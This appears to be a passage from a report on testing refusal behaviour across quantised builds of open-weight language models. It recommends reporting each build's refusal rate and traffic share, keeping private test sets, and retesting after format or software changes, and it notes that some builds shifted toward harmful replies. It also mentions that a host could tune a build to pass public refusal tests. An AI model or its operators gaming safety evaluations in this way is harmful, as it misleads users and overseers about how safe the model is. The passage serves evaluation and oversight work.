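A hosting company may run several builds at once, for example NVFP4 on new chips and an 8-bit format on old ones. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can be misleading in this case. Suppose 10% of requests go to a build that always complies with a harmful prompt, and the rest go to a build that always refuses it. The average compliance rate is 10%, but a user who sends the prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one harmful reply. The company should therefore report each build's refusal rate and share of traffic.

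Any build that handles a substantial share of requests needs its own test, though the lowest precision is a reasonable place to start. Testing only the lowest precision in service takes less work and is sensible for accuracy, which usually falls with the number of bits, but it could be badly misleading about refusal. A host that tested only Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5, which used the fewest bits per weight, would have missed the shift towards harmful replies in the other three builds.

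### Third-party builds and later changes

A developer cannot test every build that others make of its open-weight model, but it can state which builds its results cover and leave the rest to those who make or host them. Microsoft and NVIDIA already place much of the responsibility for controls on the organisations that run open-weight models. Their rule for unsigned files would extend easily to refusal, so that an organisation that cannot find a refusal test for its build would record that as an open risk.

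Developers could make those tests easier to run by releasing a refusal package modelled on Moonshot's verifier, with borderline prompts, the original model's labels and the judge's instructions. A host could tune its build to pass if the prompts were public, so the developer could keep a second set private for occasional checks. Model Risk Bench could also serve as a shared set of tests. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes it as an open suite released alongside the joint guidance.

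When a model file is a copy of a copy, readers also need its history, because the publisher's name alone does not identify every model it derives from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) proposes that buyers ask for a bill of materials listing what went into a model, and that they combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. For a quantised build, the bill of materials would list the original model, each later round of training and each format conversion.

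A statement of number format also goes out of date, so a model should be retested after any change to its weights, number formats, chat template or default decoding settings. It should also be retested on new serving software and new types of chip, since Anthropic's faults in 2025 arose there and not in the weights. In the EU, the commitment to keep documentation current would make this retesting somewhat more binding if developers included number formats in the documentation.

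Running the full test after every software update would be excessive. A short check with 200 borderline prompts would have a standard error of 3 percentage points at 18% churn, so it would detect a shift of 8.4 points four times out of five, but a shift of 3 points only about one time in six. That is enough to catch a broken template or faulty routine on the day it appears. Detecting smaller shifts would require the full set of prompts, which a host could run on a fixed schedule and whenever it introduces a new build.
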